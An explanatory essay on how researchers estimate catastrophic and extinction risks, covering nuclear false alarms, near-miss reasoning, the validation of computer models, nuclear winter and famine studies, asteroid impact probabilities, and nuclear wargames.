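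Extinction may need a different mechanism from smaller disasters. A war could not kill everyone in battle, because most people are not soldiers. It would have to kill most of them in some other way, such as famine, and also reach people on remote islands who had taken no part in it. A disease that spreads through crowded cities may die out before it reaches the last isolated groups. We can learn little about this final stage from past wars and epidemics, because none of them came near it. They are better evidence of how often humanity might face a catastrophe large enough to make extinction a serious possibility.

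### The false alarm of September 1983

Researchers have no small nuclear war between nuclear powers to extrapolate from, so they study the occasions when one might have started. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received signals from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computers indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations between the two countries were already very tense, because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

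Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he did not know this. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve many more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Ground-based radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. No missiles arrived, which showed that he was right. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

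It is hard to say how close this came to war. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would have had to believe him, the Soviet leadership would have had to decide to retaliate before radar contradicted the satellites, and somebody would have had to carry out the order. Suppose there was a 50% chance that another officer would have reported an attack, a 10% chance that the leaders would have believed the report, and a 20% chance that they would have launched in time. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of nuclear war. If the three chances were instead 10%, 1% and 10%, the result would be 0.01%, and nobody has the data to choose between these two sets of numbers.

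The same difficulty affects published estimates that multiply a chain of probabilities. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes a dispute about how likely influenza research was to cause a pandemic. Both sides used the same simple model, in which a laboratory worker becomes infected and the infection then escapes, but their answers differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

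### Luck or working safeguards

In 2014 the London research institute Chatham House published *Too Close for Comfort*, which attributes the absence of nuclear war partly to luck. According to a summary by Aghlani (2015), the report documents 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which somebody almost used nuclear weapons inadvertently. Chatham House argues that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. Other incidents were dangerous because people on the spot had so much discretion. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) describes four Soviet submarines that sailed to the Atlantic during the Cuban missile crisis with authority to launch a nuclear attack without asking Moscow.

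The political scientist Scott Sagan offered an explanation for such incidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He compared two theories about dangerous technologies. According to one, good organisations can make them very safe by adding backups and learning from mistakes. According to the other, complicated systems interact in ways that nobody foresees, and a backup can itself cause an accident. Sagan thought the history of American nuclear weapons fitted the second theory better. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder and raised the alarm. Because of faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm sounded there as an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

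Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, rejects the idea that luck saved us from nuclear war. He examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents, and concluded that the people in charge were nearly always careful and that none of the incidents came very close to war. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, similarly suggests that there may have been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis, which would mean that the alarm of 1983 did not pose one.

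The good outcomes cannot settle this disagreement. If each of Chatham House's 13 cases had carried a 50% chance of nuclear use, the chance of getting through all of them would have been about 1 in 8,000, so it is very unlikely that all of them were that dangerous. But the chance would have been about 25% if the risk was 10% each time, and 88% if it was 1%. Getting through all 13 is therefore only about 3.5 times as likely at a 1% risk as at a 10% risk, although the risk is ten times lower.

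Looking at what stopped each incident is more informative. A safeguard that works whoever is on duty gives some assurance about next time, but a good decision that depended on one person's character gives much less. In 1983 the Soviet system put a person between the satellites and the leadership, which supports Tertrais, but it did not ensure that this person would distrust the satellites. Chatham House therefore seems right that the safeguards were less reliable than the outcomes suggest, even if Tertrais is right that several more things would have had to go wrong. Mistaken use of a nuclear weapon would still be a long way from human extinction.

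Governments keep many incidents secret, so both sides work from incomplete lists. Andrew Bennett, another political scientist, thinks a fuller list could still help to establish a minimum level of risk, since there have presumably been more close calls than we know about. But calculating that minimum would also require an estimate of how likely each close call was to end in war.

### Counting disasters that did not happen

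Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for the insurance industry, has proposed using downward counterfactuals to include near misses in estimates of risk. A downward counterfactual is a version of a past event in which things turn out worse. The analyst starts with a real event, such as a hurricane that turned away from a city, and changes one detail at a time to find plausible routes to a much greater loss. The analyst can then include each route in the estimate, weighted by how probable it was.

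The method responds to a real problem with short records. If a certain kind of disaster has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, there is a 67% chance that a century of records will not contain one. According to Beard and colleagues, Woo argues that historical data will tend to underrepresent very rare events. The anthropic shadow, by contrast, concerns disasters that nobody would have survived to record. An analyst using Woo's method who gave each of the 13 nuclear incidents a 2% chance of ending in nuclear war would count 0.26 of a war instead of none.

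The 2% is her own judgement, though, and the result can be no more reliable than that judgement. The search also considers only how events could have gone worse. An insurer who counts a hurricane that narrowly missed as a quarter of a disaster should count one that narrowly hit as less than a whole disaster, because it might have missed. Otherwise the estimate will be too high. Woo's method is easier to justify as a way to find dangers that nobody had considered, because a plausible route to disaster is worth knowing about even if its probability is unclear.

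### How people respond to near misses

People do not necessarily become more careful after a near miss. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants read about the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants' ratings of the lucky manager were much closer to their ratings of the successful manager than to those of the manager whose mission failed.

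In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and decided whether to drive on despite the risk of a damaging storm. Some learned that the rover had come through similar conditions unharmed. They were more likely to drive on than the others, although both groups had the same figures for the chance of damage.

Some change in the participants' beliefs could have been reasonable, since completing a journey safely is slight evidence that the journey is safe. But a few lucky escapes should hardly change the beliefs of someone who already has good estimates of the risk. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses had made the same probability feel less dangerous. The missions were imaginary and a bad decision had little consequence for the participants, so the effect may differ in size among people who command real weapons.

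In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, published as *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley and Dillon found that people's response to a near miss depends on how they see it. Participants took fewer precautions against hurricanes when they saw a past near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more when they saw it as one that almost happened. The alarm of September 1983 can be seen either way.

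## Computer models of catastrophes

The curves that Clauset and Marani fitted describe how often disasters of each size have happened, whereas a computer model has to include how they happen. Modellers start with laws that scientists have established elsewhere, such as those governing how air moves and how particles absorb sunlight. They add assumed inputs, such as the amount of smoke from a burning city, and a computer calculates the consequences one short time step after another. A climate model, for example, divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates the temperature, wind and moisture in each box for every few minutes of simulated time.

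Beard and colleagues describe models as a way to study extinction indirectly. A model can represent an event unlike anything on record, such as 100 cities burning in the same week. But its result, such as how cold the next summer would be, always depends on whether the laws it uses hold in those conditions and whether the inputs are about right.

### Checking the code and checking the model

A computer model can be wrong because the program solves its equations incorrectly or because the equations do not describe the world. Verification means checking for the first kind of error. Engineers run the program on a problem already solved by hand, or repeat a calculation with smaller steps to see whether the answer changes. Validation means comparing the model's output with observations of the thing it models. Babuška and Oden argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (2006) that engineers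 can verify a program with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck.

Researchers cannot validate a model of nuclear war against what actually happens, as weather forecasters do daily, so they test its parts separately against data from volcanic eruptions, wildfires and ordinary harvests. They then need a theory of how the parts interact, as did the reactor engineers Häfele described.

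### Why nobody can prove a model of the Earth correct

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that a statement can be proved true only in a closed system, where nothing outside the stated conditions can affect the result. Mathematics and logic are closed in this sense, but nature is open. In the paper's example, a woman says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay at home and revise a paper. It rains, but she goes out. Her statement seems false until a friend learns that she went out because her mother had died, which shows that the statement was honest but incomplete.

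Models of the Earth always leave something out. An engineer predicting where polluted groundwater will flow can measure the rock in a few boreholes, but has to assume what lies between them. Drilling enough holes to find out would change the flow.

When the output of such a model disagrees with observations, it is often hard to tell which assumption is wrong. Agreement creates a worse problem, because different models can produce the same output and two errors can cancel out. Suppose a modeller assumes that a long-burning fire makes smoke, and rain removes it, twice as fast as they really do. The model would give the right amount of smoke overhead while the fire burned, but would predict that the sky clears too soon afterwards.

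Modellers often adjust uncertain inputs until the output fits past data, which is called calibration. Some set aside part of the data to test the model later. According to Oreskes and colleagues, they usually have to adjust the model again when it fails this test, so the data they set aside becomes part of the calibration too. They cite a review of five studies that compared the predictions of old groundwater models with what later happened, and none of the models had predicted it accurately.

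The logical part of this argument applies to all of science, since nobody can prove Newton's laws either. Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can confirm a model to some degree, and more strongly when the observations are many and varied. So the fact that a model of a catastrophe can't be proved is a poor reason to dismiss it. It matters more which parts of the model have passed tests they could have failed, and how far the catastrophe is from the conditions of those tests.

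### Experiment or inference

Philosophers disagree about whether running a simulation is a kind of experiment. Wendy Parker (2009), in *Does Matter Really Matter?*, argues that it is, because the researcher intervenes in a real physical system, the programmed computer, and observes what happens. Whether the result applies to another system depends on whether the computer resembles that system in the relevant ways, which is also true of experiments on mice.

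Monte Carlo simulations use random numbers to sample the possible outcomes of a process. In *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments* (2012), Claus Beisbart and John Norton regard them as long arguments that a computer carries out, with the modeller's assumptions as premises and the output as the conclusion.

Their view is more useful for judging evidence about extinction. An experiment on the thing itself can reveal a process nobody knew about, whereas a simulation can reveal only what follows from its assumptions, which may still be surprising. People seldom know everything their beliefs imply, so a calculation can reasonably change their minds without any new observation. By the early 1980s scientists knew that cities burn, that smoke is dark and that crops need sunlight, but hardly anyone had worked out what these facts implied about a nuclear war.

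### Nuclear winter

In the theory of nuclear winter, nuclear weapons set cities on fire, and some of the soot from the fires reaches the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that begins roughly 10 kilometres up. There is no rain there to wash the soot out, so it blocks sunlight for years. The ground cools, harvests fail and people starve, including in countries that took no part in the war.

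Richard Turco, Brian Toon and three colleagues, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published the best-known early calculation of nuclear war's effect on the climate in *Nuclear Winter* (1983). They found that for many wars involving several thousand megatons of explosives, average daylight could fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons could cause months of freezing weather if the weapons hit large cities. In a companion paper, Paul Ehrlich and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out human extinction.

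The 1983 model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it had no winds to spread the smoke unevenly and no oceans to warm the land. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider included both in a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, so much of the extreme cold had come from the simplification. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (1986), they judged that the apocalyptic conclusions now had a vanishingly low probability. Later models that included more of the stratosphere found that the soot stayed up for years instead of weeks or months, which made the problem look worse again in that one respect.

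At the request of Congress, a committee of scientists reviewed this research in the US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee found that uncertainty accumulates along the chain and is greatest for the fires and for how people would respond. It ran no models of its own and did not predict the outcome of any particular war.

The number of weapons used in a modelled war is an assumption about human decisions, which researchers study mainly with wargames. Many earlier studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of large warheads, but countries no longer have that many. Some assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, though the committee thinks it would more likely use about half. The committee suggests that modellers start with wars of 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, and a single explosion.

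### The Kuwait oil fires

Early in 1991 Sagan, Turco and others warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might rise high enough to damage harvests across much of southern Asia. Retreating Iraqi troops then set fire to more than 600 wells. Sagan wrote in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995) that it was dark at noon and temperatures around the Persian Gulf fell by 4 to 6 °C, but that little smoke reached the stratosphere and Asia was spared. Research aircraft found that the smoke generally stayed below about 6 kilometres, where rain and clouds could remove it.

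The forecast had assumed that sunlight would heat the dark smoke and make it rise much further. The fires showed that this does not happen to smoke from scattered oil wells that starts low in the atmosphere. Hundreds of separate fires spread over a desert do not produce the single enormous column of hot air that can form over a burning city, so the oil fires did not refute nuclear winter. Smoke from the Hamburg firestorm of 1943 reached an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres.

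Still, the episode is a reason to trust Sagan and Turco's confidence somewhat less, because they had applied similar reasoning to a case they could check and got it wrong. The fault was not in modelling as such, since meteorologists at the British Met Office also used a computer model and expected the effects to be regional.

### How much soot

The National Academies break the amount of soot down into four factors:

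soot = area burned × fuel per square metre × share of the fuel that burns × soot per kilogram burned

Small disagreements about each factor multiply. The table applies two sets of assumptions to a fire of 10 square kilometres, slightly smaller than the firestorm at Hiroshima. Both sets are within the range of published figures.

| | Higher assumptions | Lower assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel per square metre | 40 kg | 20 kg |
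| Share of the fuel that burns | 75% | 50% |
| Soot per kilogram burned | 20 g | 7.7 g |
| Total soot | 6,000 tonnes | 770 tonnes |

The higher yield of 20 grams per kilogram comes from Toon and colleagues. Measurements of burning buildings average about 7.7 grams, and forest fires produce about half a gram. But oil burning on the sea after the Deepwater Horizon spill produced 39 to 53 grams, so a city with a lot of fuel oil and plastic might produce more than the average for buildings.

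Many climate studies also assume that every nuclear explosion starts a firestorm, in which separate fires merge and draw in air from all sides. The committee considers this unlikely. Researchers who studied the fires of the Second World War concluded that a firestorm needs about 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, light winds, and half the buildings in an area burning at once. The committee knew of no climate study that had applied these conditions. Hiroshima had barely enough fuel to meet the first condition. The fire at Nagasaki covered about a quarter of the area of Hiroshima's, perhaps because there was less fuel and hills shielded parts of the city from the heat.

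### How high the soot goes

The sharpest dispute is between Jon Reisner's group at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and a group of climate scientists that includes Toon and Alan Robock of Rutgers University. Both groups have modelled a war in which India and Pakistan use 100 weapons about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Robock's group found that about 5 million tonnes of soot would cool the world by more than 1 °C for several years. Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated how the fires would spread and found that too little soot would rise high enough to have much effect on the climate.

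The two groups' totals for soot are close. Reisner's worst case produced 3.69 million tonnes, and the National Academies note that both figures are comparable to a year's soot from all the world's wildfires. Reisner's group counted all the burned fuel as soot, which is 50 times the yield that Toon assumed. To produce slightly less soot, its fires must have burned well under a fiftieth as much fuel. The groups therefore disagree about how much fuel burns as well as how high the smoke rises, and the first affects the second because a fire with less fuel gives off less heat and lifts its smoke less far.

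Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected in 2019 that Reisner had simulated a suburb, which has less to burn than a city centre. They also objected that the simulation covered only 40 minutes, with strong winds and dry air. In moister air, condensing water vapour releases heat that can lift a plume several kilometres higher. Reisner's group replied with simulations that had much more fuel. One produced the violent winds of a firestorm, but the group still found little soot reaching the stratosphere.

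A third team, Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, varied the amount of fuel in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). They linked a detailed model of single smoke plumes to a global climate model. When 10 kilograms of fuel burned per square metre, the soot soon fell out of the lower atmosphere and had no global effect, but when 160 kilograms burned, it reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth.

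Much therefore depends on which figure is closer to a real target. Estimates for Hamburg in 1943 run from about 146 to 195 kilograms, whereas one study put the average for American cities at only 14 to 21. The data for Indian cities are thin. Researchers surveyed 35 residential buildings in Kanpur in the early 1990s and found about 30 kilograms per square metre of floor. The amount per square metre of ground also depends on how many storeys the buildings have and how close together they are. Surveys of likely target cities would probably do more to settle this dispute than further climate simulations.

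In October 2025, scientists were still divided over the climate effects of nuclear war, according to Ross (2025) in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*

### Wildfires and volcanoes as partial tests

In August 2017 forest fires in British Columbia created storm clouds that carried smoke to a height of about 12 kilometres. Pengfei Yu and colleagues, including Toon and Robock, tracked the smoke in *Black Carbon Lofts Wildfire Smoke High into the Stratosphere* (2019). Sunlight warmed the dark smoke, and it rose to 23 kilometres within two months. Models of nuclear winter rely on the same process, so the observations could have counted against them. The smoke's lifetime was 40% shorter than in a standard model, apparently because chemical reactions broke down its organic material.

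The Australian fires of 2019–2020 were a larger example, and some of their smoke reached an altitude of 35 kilometres. The National Academies used satellite data to estimate that about 28% of the particles from the fires reached the stratosphere. The uncertainty is ±27 percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or more than half.

Both cases make it more believable that city smoke could reach the stratosphere and stay there, but city smoke would differ in composition from wildfire smoke. Black carbon, the part that absorbs the most sunlight, made up only about 2 to 2.5% of the wildfire smoke. Some nuclear war studies have assumed that the smoke in the stratosphere would be pure black carbon, which would rise faster and last longer. The 2017 fires put about 0.3 million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, including roughly 6,000 tonnes of black carbon. The smallest war Robock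 modelled would put up about 800 times as much black carbon.

Volcanoes offer a better test of how the climate responds when particles block the sun. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, James Hansen's group at NASA used a climate model to forecast that the world would cool by about half a degree, and it did. Hansen's group could start from particles already in the stratosphere, whereas Sagan and Turco, in their failed forecast for Kuwait, first had to predict whether the smoke would get there. But volcanic particles mostly reflect sunlight rather than absorb it as smoke does, and Pinatubo blocked far less sunlight than a large nuclear war would.

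### From cold to famine

Lili Xia and colleagues, again including Toon and Robock, extended the chain to food in *Global Food Insecurity and Famine from Reduced Crop, Marine Fishery and Livestock Production* (2022). They fed six amounts of soot into a climate model and used the resulting weather in models of crops and fisheries. They then compared each country's available food with its people's needs, assuming an initial world population of 6.7 billion.

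| Soot in the stratosphere | War | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 255 million |
| 47 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, larger weapons | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | United States and Russia | 5.3 billion |

These figures are based on the assumption that international trade stops and each country gives as many people as it can enough food to survive, while everyone else gets nothing and dies. No government would divide food this exactly. Some people would hoard it, and others would live for a while on less than they needed. The figures also leave out most of what people might do to produce more food. Morgan Rivers and colleagues (2024) calculated that continued trade and a rapid switch to foods that need little sunlight could prevent much of the famine.

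Xia and colleagues had no comparable event to test these steps against. Agricultural scientists can test crop models on ordinary bad seasons, but the committee found few models of sudden cooling and many of warming. It warned that researchers cannot simply reverse their results for gradual warming, because gradual change gives plants and people time to adapt. The death tolls show how badly a failure of farming on this scale could hurt people, but they depend too much on the soot estimates and the rules for sharing food to be forecasts.

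### From famine to extinction

A catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity would still leave about 80 million people. Even in Xia's worst case, about a billion people still have food after two years. For humanity to go extinct, something else would have to kill all of them or stop them having children. Disease, fighting over food, and the loss of fuel and fertiliser might all contribute, but researchers have hardly modelled how these would combine over the following decades.

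Some survivors of a nuclear winter would probably be on islands in the southern hemisphere. Xia's team found that Australia and New Zealand would suffer much less than most countries, partly because Australians could eat the wheat that their country normally exports. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2022) compared islands as refuges from a nuclear winter and reached similar conclusions, adding Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as places that might keep producing enough food. They ranked the islands by their resources but did not simulate what would happen to the people on them.

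ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. That view is reasonable, but the famine models give it only limited support. They show survivors because they assume the remaining food is shared efficiently and stop counting deaths after two years.

Observations become less relevant towards the end of the chain:

| Link | Closest observations | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons to fires | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Modern cities |
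| Fires to soot | Burning buildings and oil | A whole city on fire |
| Soot to the stratosphere | Hamburg, Kuwait, wildfires | Large amounts of city smoke |
| Particles to cooling | Mount Pinatubo | Darker particles in far larger amounts |
| Cooling to lost harvests | Ordinary bad seasons | Several years without a proper summer |
| Lost harvests to deaths | Past famines | Famine in most countries at once |
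| Deaths to extinction | None | The whole link |

### Asteroids, where astronomers can watch part of the chain

Models of asteroids start from much better evidence. An asteroid's path depends mainly on gravity, and astronomers can photograph it, predict where it will be next week and then check. In October 2008 they discovered one a few metres across and correctly calculated that it would hit Sudan in less than a day.

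Computer models of asteroid orbits produce probabilities of impact, because nobody can measure an orbit perfectly. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. NASA's estimate of its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 rose to 3.1% on 18 February 2025, then fell below 0.01% within a week.

The estimated chance that a harmless asteroid will hit the Earth often rises before it falls. Suppose an asteroid's possible positions on the critical day are spread evenly along a line a million kilometres long. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if it lies on the line, the chance of a hit is about 1.3%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%. Further observations will probably shorten the line until the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance then drops to almost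 nothing. An estimate of about 3% is not a mistake just because the asteroid misses, since about 97 of every 100 asteroids with such an estimate should miss.

Engineers have also tested a defence against asteroids. On 26 September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft deliberately crashed into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Each orbit had taken nearly 12 hours, and the crash shortened it by about 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success.

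Before the impact, modellers could calculate the push from the spacecraft itself but were unsure how much the debris flying off the surface would add. Their simulations put the total push at about one to five times that of the spacecraft alone, depending on the assumed strength and structure of the asteroid. Measurements afterwards put it at about 3.6 times. The exact value depends on the mass of Dimorphos, which the European spacecraft Hera is due to measure after it arrives in late 2026. Beisbart and Norton's distinction matters here because more simulations could not have supplied the answer while the surface remained unknown.

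Neither 2024 YR4 nor Dimorphos was large enough to threaten humanity. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide, like the one that struck 66 million years ago, would have about 240,000 times the mass of Dimorphos at the same density, so DART is weak evidence that anyone could divert it. If it hit, dust and soot would block the sun, and estimates of the death toll would depend on the same untested links between darkness, famine and extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that some researchers consider extinction a serious risk after such an impact, while others think some groups of people would survive. Astronomers can therefore estimate the chance of an impact far more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance that it would kill everyone.

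### Why agreement between models can add little

How much agreement between models strengthens the evidence depends on how independent the models are. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an estimate of the soot from a war is roughly right, and that severe cooling will follow the war only if it is. A researcher is 80% sure that this much soot would cause severe cooling, so she puts the probability of severe cooling after the war at 32%. If ten climate models then use the same estimate and all produce severe cooling, she might become 99% sure of the soot's effect, but her probability of severe cooling would rise only to 39.6%. A hundred more models could not raise it above 40%, because none of them tests the estimate of soot.

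Studies of nuclear winter are not fully independent of one another. Several start from the same soot estimates, and many of their authors have worked together for decades. The National Academies point out that predictions of how the oceans would respond rely on a single model of the Earth. Disagreement between studies can be more useful than agreement, as when Reisner's and Robock's differing results drew attention to the fuel in cities.

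The committee recommends a series of projects in which different teams run their models on the same inputs, as climate scientists already do for global warming. If every team starts with the same soot estimate, any difference in the cooling they predict must come from the climate models, so researchers can see how uncertain the step from soot to cooling is. To check the soot estimate itself, they will need better measurements of what cities contain and how it burns.

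## Wargames and role-play exercises

Modellers of nuclear winter have to assume how many weapons would be used in a war, because the number would depend on what a few leaders decided over hours or days. A wargame replaces that assumption with a record of what players did in the leaders' place. They have limited time, do not know what the other side is planning, and have to commit to a choice.

A wargame still contains a model, because rules or referees determine the result of each move. It can be wrong in the same ways as a computer model. It can also mislead if the players do not behave as the real decision-makers would.

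### Two games at RAND

In the mid-1950s, two groups at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, designed rival games about the conflict with the Soviet Union, both called the Cold War Game. John Emery reconstructs the two games from RAND's archives in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021).

RAND's mathematicians hoped to test strategies much as a laboratory tests materials. One of them, Olaf Helmer, compared a player to an "analogue computer" that receives stimuli and produces decisions. The players jointly managed 19 countries, each with an economy of five commodities, and could see one another's boards. Fixed rules determined the result of every move, and a table gave the effect of a hydrogen bomb as a percentage of the target's capital, population and armed forces.

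Players in the mathematicians' games used nuclear weapons repeatedly. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union bombed each other in their early moves, and a third player, who controlled an invented Middle East, then occupied both. The final round covered about two years of imagined time and ended when atomic war broke out.

RAND's social scientists rejected this design as unrealistic and made their own. Specialists played the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries. They could attempt any move, but referees could reject it as infeasible or leak it to the other side. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of important people. The group played four games between February 1955 and April 1956. The third lasted four weeks. The fourth took up nearly all the players' time for a month, and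 three senior diplomats joined it. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four games.

### Emotion and its rivals

Emery attributes the difference to emotion, arguing that realistic play made the social scientists' players feel the weight of their decisions, whereas the mathematicians' abstract rules turned mass death into one more quantity. W. P. Davison of RAND wrote in 1958 that players acquired "a sense of crushing responsibility". Players who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the officials they had criticised.

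This is plausible, but the games differed in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of emotion. The mathematicians' rules seem to have rewarded striking first. For some attacks, a hydrogen bomb killed 30% of the target's population, but only 15% if the attacker had already been hit that year. A player who thought war was coming therefore had a good reason to start it, regardless of how he felt about killing people.

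The social scientists also told most of their teams to act as they judged their governments would. Neither superpower had ever used a nuclear weapon against the other, so a player who followed this instruction well would probably have been cautious even if the game bored him. The American team was free to choose whatever strategy it thought best, so the instruction doesn't explain its restraint, although the referees could reject a move that did not fit a country's past behaviour. The mathematicians also had only one political scientist among their players, whereas the social scientists' game was full of people who studied or practised diplomacy.

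Emery concedes that it is not certain why the mathematicians' players were so ready to use nuclear weapons, and suggests that some may have been deliberately pushing the game's limits. RAND recorded an entire two-week game in 1954 but later had no machine that could play the recordings.

Four games are also a small sample. If each of the social scientists' games had a one in four chance of nuclear use, all four would still end without it about a third of the time.

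The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) adopted the social scientists' format, and its games provide a larger sample. Emery reports that the political scientist Reid Pauly studied 26 of these games, played between 1958 and 1972, and found nuclear use in only two. RAND's result was therefore probably not a fluke. But Pauly found that players mostly explained their restraint by deterrence, practicality and reputation, and rarely by morality. Emery responds that the professional language of strategy discouraged people from voicing moral reasons. He may be right, but then the records of what players said can hardly confirm or refute his theory. To separate the effect of emotion from other influences, researchers would have to run the same game many times and change only how realistic it was.

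### SIGNAL

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but researchers have recently begun to run wargames with control groups. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) examines whether countries that have smaller nuclear weapons as well as large ones are more likely to use nuclear weapons at all. Some strategists think smaller weapons prevent war because an enemy will believe a threat to use them, while others think such weapons make nuclear war more tempting.

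In the online game SIGNAL, three players run invented countries on a map of hexagons. For five rounds they compete to build towns and bases, gather resources and avoid losing territory. Two of the three have nuclear weapons. In the 209 control games, they had only high-yield weapons, each of which destroyed six hexagons. In the 216 treatment games, they also had a low-yield weapon that destroyed one hexagon and an electromagnetic pulse weapon that disabled the infrastructure on one hexagon. Some players came through a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and others through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

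The smaller weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by only 2%, and the published coefficients imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games with or without them. Games that ended in a nuclear exchange were just as common in the control group, so a single SIGNAL game that ended that way would have been no evidence against the smaller weapons, even though it would have looked like a warning about them.

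The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of a third in the odds to a rise of more than half. Some players may have waited for the last round, when nobody could retaliate. When Reddie and Goldblum left that round out, the estimated rise in the odds grew to 24%, which could still easily be due to chance.

They also asked the question in a survey of 208 people. Respondents read about a rival country that planned a military base nearby, then about a cyber attack, then about a nuclear threat, and said what they would advise their leader to do. Here the smaller weapons had a large effect, raising the share of respondents who recommended using nuclear weapons at some point from about 33% to between 60% and 64% (the article's text and results table give slightly different figures).

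The survey's format probably explains part of this gap. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those with the smaller weapons had more nuclear actions to choose from. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only first choices, the share choosing a nuclear option rose from about 9% to 15%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Survey respondents also faced no consequences for recommending a nuclear action, whereas a player in SIGNAL has to spend resources to prepare a weapon and may suffer retaliation for using it.

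However, the game may have hidden a real effect, because players used nuclear weapons so often in the control games that there was limited room for an increase. Reddie and Goldblum say they would ideally check a new method against real cases, but there are almost none, so they compared it with a survey instead. Without more real cases, we can't tell which method is right when the two disagree.

SIGNAL's players may have been more willing to use nuclear weapons than a president would be, because they were playing for a score, nobody could die, and each of them decided alone, without advisers or voters. Most had no experience of government. Experience made little difference within SIGNAL, but Pauly found that senior officials and experts were more reluctant than other players to use nuclear weapons.

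### The International Crisis Wargame

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) recruited players more like the people who would make such decisions. Their International Crisis Wargame, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, had 580 players in places including the US Naval War College, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. More than half had at least 15 years of professional experience, although only about 16% described themselves as nuclear experts.

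The players formed 115 teams, usually of four to six, and each team acted as the cabinet of an invented country. In the first scenario, a nuclear-armed neighbour had stirred up an uprising in one of the country's regions and taken control there. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from a list of 16 actions.

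The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four groups. Teams in the first group learned that they had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. The third group was told both things and the fourth neither. Many scholars had expected the vulnerable countries to be the dangerous ones, because a government that fears losing control of its nuclear weapons might use them while it can.

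| What the team had | Teams that used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|
| A cyber weapon | 21% |
| A cyber weapon and a vulnerability | 11% |
| A vulnerability | 0% |
| Neither | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% of teams did, and all of them had the cyber weapon. Vulnerable teams said their weakness made them more careful, partly because they doubted their own weapons would work.

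If the four groups were about equal in size, only about nine teams used nuclear weapons. All nine were in the half of the teams that had the cyber weapon. The chance of that would have been about 1 in 500 if the weapon had made no difference, so it probably mattered. But nine teams are a weak basis for estimating how often any outcome would occur. The relevant sample is also 115 teams, not 580 participants, because people who decide together are not independent.

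Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. This is only partly fair to the players, who were told in their briefing that the cyber weapon had a high probability of success. The teams without the weapon provide better evidence of overconfidence, because slightly more than 30% of them included one in their plans anyway in the second scenario.

The game had no opposing side to respond to a team's plan, and the second scenario was the same whatever the team had done in the first. The researchers chose this design to compare teams directly, but it leaves out the exchange of moves by which a real crisis might escalate. They also made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one would probably be, so that nobody could attribute a lack of effect to a weak weapon.

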